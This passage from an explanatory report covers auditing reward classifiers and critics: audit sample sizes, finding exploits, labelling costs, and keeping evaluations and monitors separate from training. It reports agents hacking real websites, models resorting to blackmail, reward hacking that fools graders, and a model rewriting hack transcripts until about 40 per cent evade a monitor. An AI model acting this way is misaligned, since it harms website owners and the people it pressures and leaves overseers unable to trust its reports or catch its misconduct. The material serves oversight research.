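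Reviewers should record whether the task succeeded, the type of each failure, and any side effects. Under Robometer, the share of attempts in which the arm pulled out the upper drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points. The share of wrong-object failures, which exclude attempts that opened both drawers, rose by 10.9 points.

Counting failures by type takes more attempts because each count is smaller. If about a fifth of attempts fail in a particular way, chance alone can easily make two separate samples of 120 attempts differ by 10 percentage points, and two samples of 512 by 5. Samples of 512 would very probably reveal the first drawer policy's rise of about 11 points but could easily fail to show the second policy's rise of 3.8. Luo and colleagues needed five training runs, all tested from the same starting conditions, to establish the smaller rise.

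### How many episodes to audit

Suppose a success classifier accepts several thousand episodes. A person checks 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds that every one really succeeded. If 1 per cent of the accepted episodes were false successes, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The person can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. One false success among the 300 episodes would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. In general, a clean random sample of n episodes gives an upper limit of about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes. At 30 seconds each, watching 3,000 episodes takes 25 hours, compared with two and a half hours for 300.

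The limit depends on the reviewer being right. If the reviewer misses a fifth of false successes, finding none in a sample of 300 episodes shows only that the rate is below about 1.25 per cent. Episodes that the reviewer can't judge have to count as possible false successes. The person who labelled Chen's robot clips couldn't judge about a third of them, and an audit with that many unclear episodes would establish very little.

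Checking only the 300 highest-scoring episodes puts no upper limit on the failure rate among accepted episodes, because those 300 don't represent the rest. Suppose a classifier accepts 10,000 attempts to insert a plug. In 2,000 of them the plug only rests against the socket, and the classifier gives these a score of 0.90, while it gives real insertions 0.95 or more. A reviewer who checks the top 300 will see only real insertions, even though a fifth of the accepted attempts failed.

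Reviewing the highest-scoring attempts helps to find exploits, since strong optimisation moves a policy towards exploits that score well. If an exploit accounts for 10 of the 10,000 accepted attempts, a random sample of 300 has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. If those 10 have the highest scores, a reviewer who watches the top 10 finds them all. The second drawer policy's highest-scoring attempts were mostly wrong-object failures, so a few minutes of video would have revealed the problem. It makes sense to review both the top-scoring attempts and a random sample, but to estimate the error rate only from the random sample.

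An audit's results also apply only to the policy that produced the audited episodes. The Road Runner agent found its exploit after 16 million frames, so an audit at 10 million could not have detected it. Audits therefore have to continue until training ends, and a sudden rise in the detector's score is a good reason to run an extra one.

Random audits give little protection against rare disasters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes an Anthropic evaluation in which AI agents had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In three incidents, agents hacked real websites, and the company did not notice until it carried out a large review of old records. If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 300 runs would have had a 0.6 per cent chance of including one. Targeted tests are the alternative, but someone has to think of them. In an assessment of its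 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Keeping evaluation separate from training

AI companies have begun to describe how they keep their tests of language models out of training. In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it used none of its alignment test scenarios in training and wrote several of the prompts anew for each run. Its public test datasets contain canary strings, marker texts that let developers find the datasets and exclude them from training.

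An April 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes keeping monitoring and audits, tests of fixes, and training data separate. Anthropic does not train on the results of its monitoring and audits, or adjust fixes until they pass them. When either reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and try out fixes against that test. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. This process is slow, and the fixes for one problem, models resorting to blackmail, took several months to develop.

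The same report provides evidence for keeping monitors out of training. A key part of Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught about 90 per cent of realistic examples of reward hacking. One it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had caught, to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against the monitor. Training against the monitor could create similar pressure, although a policy would normally receive only the monitor's score, not its reasoning.

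Separation can fail by accident, as it did when a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a review published with Anthropic's August 2026 report adds that a mechanism for excluding data failed repeatedly and that some evaluations leaked into training data. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the lapses involving written reasoning, but notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on that reasoning. It also credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem.

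Outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them, but cannot easily tell whether other companies have had similar ones. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* therefore calls for third parties to confirm that Anthropic does not train against its alignment evaluations. It seems reasonable to ask the same of every developer.

Repeated testing can weaken an evaluation even if none of its data enters training. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, objects to running the same evaluations on many versions of a model and using the results to guide training until the model passes most of them. Passing is then weaker evidence that the released version is aligned. Repeated audits have the same problem. If 1 per cent of accepted episodes are false successes at every checkpoint, each audit of 300 episodes has a 5 per cent chance of finding none. A team that audits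 20 checkpoints, looking for one with a clean result to release, has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one, although none of the checkpoints is better than the others.

The separate measure must also make different mistakes from the training signal. Otherwise both can fail together, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments did. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes lowering the reward when a language-model judge flags harmful behaviour in training, and also running an automated alignment audit. Such an audit would add little if its judge made the same mistakes as the training judge. In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model for traits such as truthfulness, then tested it on evaluations with different subjects, tasks and grading procedures. Differences in grading matter more if a model reasons about its grader. In another post, OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of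 several leading models explicitly reason about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter separation for testing, called silent monitoring. The monitor receives records of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports only to human evaluators. It never changes the agent's inputs or rewards, and never writes anywhere the agent can read. The disadvantage is that its findings do not directly correct the agent's behaviour. The agent may also work out that something is monitoring it, so other safeguards must still work if it does.

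### The price of fresh labels

Detectors need new labels as a policy's behaviour changes. For hazard detectors, *Trial without Error* gives a formula for the human time this takes:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time a person needs to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the detector needs to learn from. For the Pong Blocker, Saunders and colleagues give t = 0.8 seconds, ρ = 166 and N = 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

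The time was short because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that careful, the labelling would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds

Labelling enough observations to teach a detector where the bottom of the screen is would take a person about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person could label an observation in 0.1 seconds at the fastest, and at that speed the work would still take two weeks.

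The safer an agent is, the more labeling it takes to train a hazard detector, because a safe agent provides few examples of danger. This affects robots that start from a competent policy, and any repair that reduces violations increases the labeling needed in the next round. Some hazards also appear only late in a task. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching an agent until it had reached every room with a dangerous ledge in Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year.

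One way to reduce the labelling time is to cause hazards on purpose. When Thananjeyan and colleagues did this for Recovery RL's basic block task, they got about one violation every 55 steps. With Pong's values for t and N, that rate would cut the labelling to about an hour and a half. However, deliberate accidents may not resemble those a trained policy has later, such as waiting in a corner of the screen to die.

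Another way is to call the person only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. Saunders and colleagues point out that the program deciding when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is almost as hard as building the original detector.

Checking old labels takes much less effort. Saunders and colleagues looked for mistakes in their training data partly by checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the recorded label. This directs the person to suspicious examples, but it can't reveal a hazard that never appeared in the data.

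### How much error each use can tolerate

How much of this work is necessary depends on what the detector's output does.

| Use | What the detector has to get right | Most harmful error | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering recorded attempts | The order of finished attempts | A failure ranked among the best | Fairly high |
| Shaping a policy | Progress and setbacks at each step | False credit that the policy can repeat | Very low |
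| Gating actions | Every dangerous action, before it happens | A missed hazard | Almost none for misses, more for false alarms |
| Stopping an attempt | Whether the attempt is over, at the right moment | A false success that ends the attempt | Low, especially if stopping affects the reward |

If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, a gate has to catch every attempt. The untrained Pong agent attempted 120 catastrophes in about 20,000 observations, so a gate that caught 99 per cent of them would still let about one through on average. False alarms matter less, unless there are so many that the agent can't learn.

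Stopping rules can fail badly even when the detector looks accurate overall. On one set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that the stopping rule in Robometer's published recipe fired on 73 per cent of successes and 89 per cent of wrong-object failures. Stopping early also hides what the robot would have done next. Letting a random share of attempts continue after the stop signal would show this, but would use some robot time.

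A detector can instead warn of failure. Liang and colleagues describe one such monitor, SAFE, which raises an alarm when its failure score passes a threshold calibrated on successful runs. That calibration can control how often the alarm interrupts a good run, but measuring how often it misses a bad one requires testing it on real failures.

Liang and colleagues suggest introducing a detector in stages. The detector would first select and filter recorded attempts, then choose between possible actions and reject behaviour already known to be bad, then guide controlled updates to a policy. Full optimisation against its score would come last. This order lets a team find many of the detector's errors before a policy can learn from them.

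### When nobody can measure the outcome

An independent measure of success is often available but impractical to use on every attempt, and it can still be used on some of them. A person could hardly grade all of QT-Opt's practice grasps, but at five seconds each, a random 300 would take only 25 minutes. Kim and colleagues used an infrared camera to find out whether wax had overheated, and a laboratory could attach one to a single test robot even if the robots in use had only colour cameras. Some tasks may have no independent measure, and these are likely to be the ones that most need it, because learned critics are most useful where success is hard to measure.

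People can also test a critic on cases where they already know the answer, as Anthropic did with its examples of reward hacking. This shows whether the critic catches the failures the testers thought of, but a policy may find others. A second critic can help if it makes different errors, though Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can never reveal an error that all the critics share.

Critics could at least flag cases where they lack the evidence to judge, but none of the evaluators in Liang and colleagues' benchmark could do this. Liang and colleagues mention ProgressLM, a model that can answer "unanswerable", but it gives that answer when the video does not match a reference demonstration, not when the camera has missed the important part. For now, a person has to identify the unclear cases.

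The objection holds for tasks where even a slow and expensive inspection could not show whether the agent succeeded. Auditors then have nothing to compare the critic's scores with, so finding no errors is weak evidence that the critic is accurate. The safest use of a critic on such a task is to sort attempts for people to examine, without training a policy on its scores.
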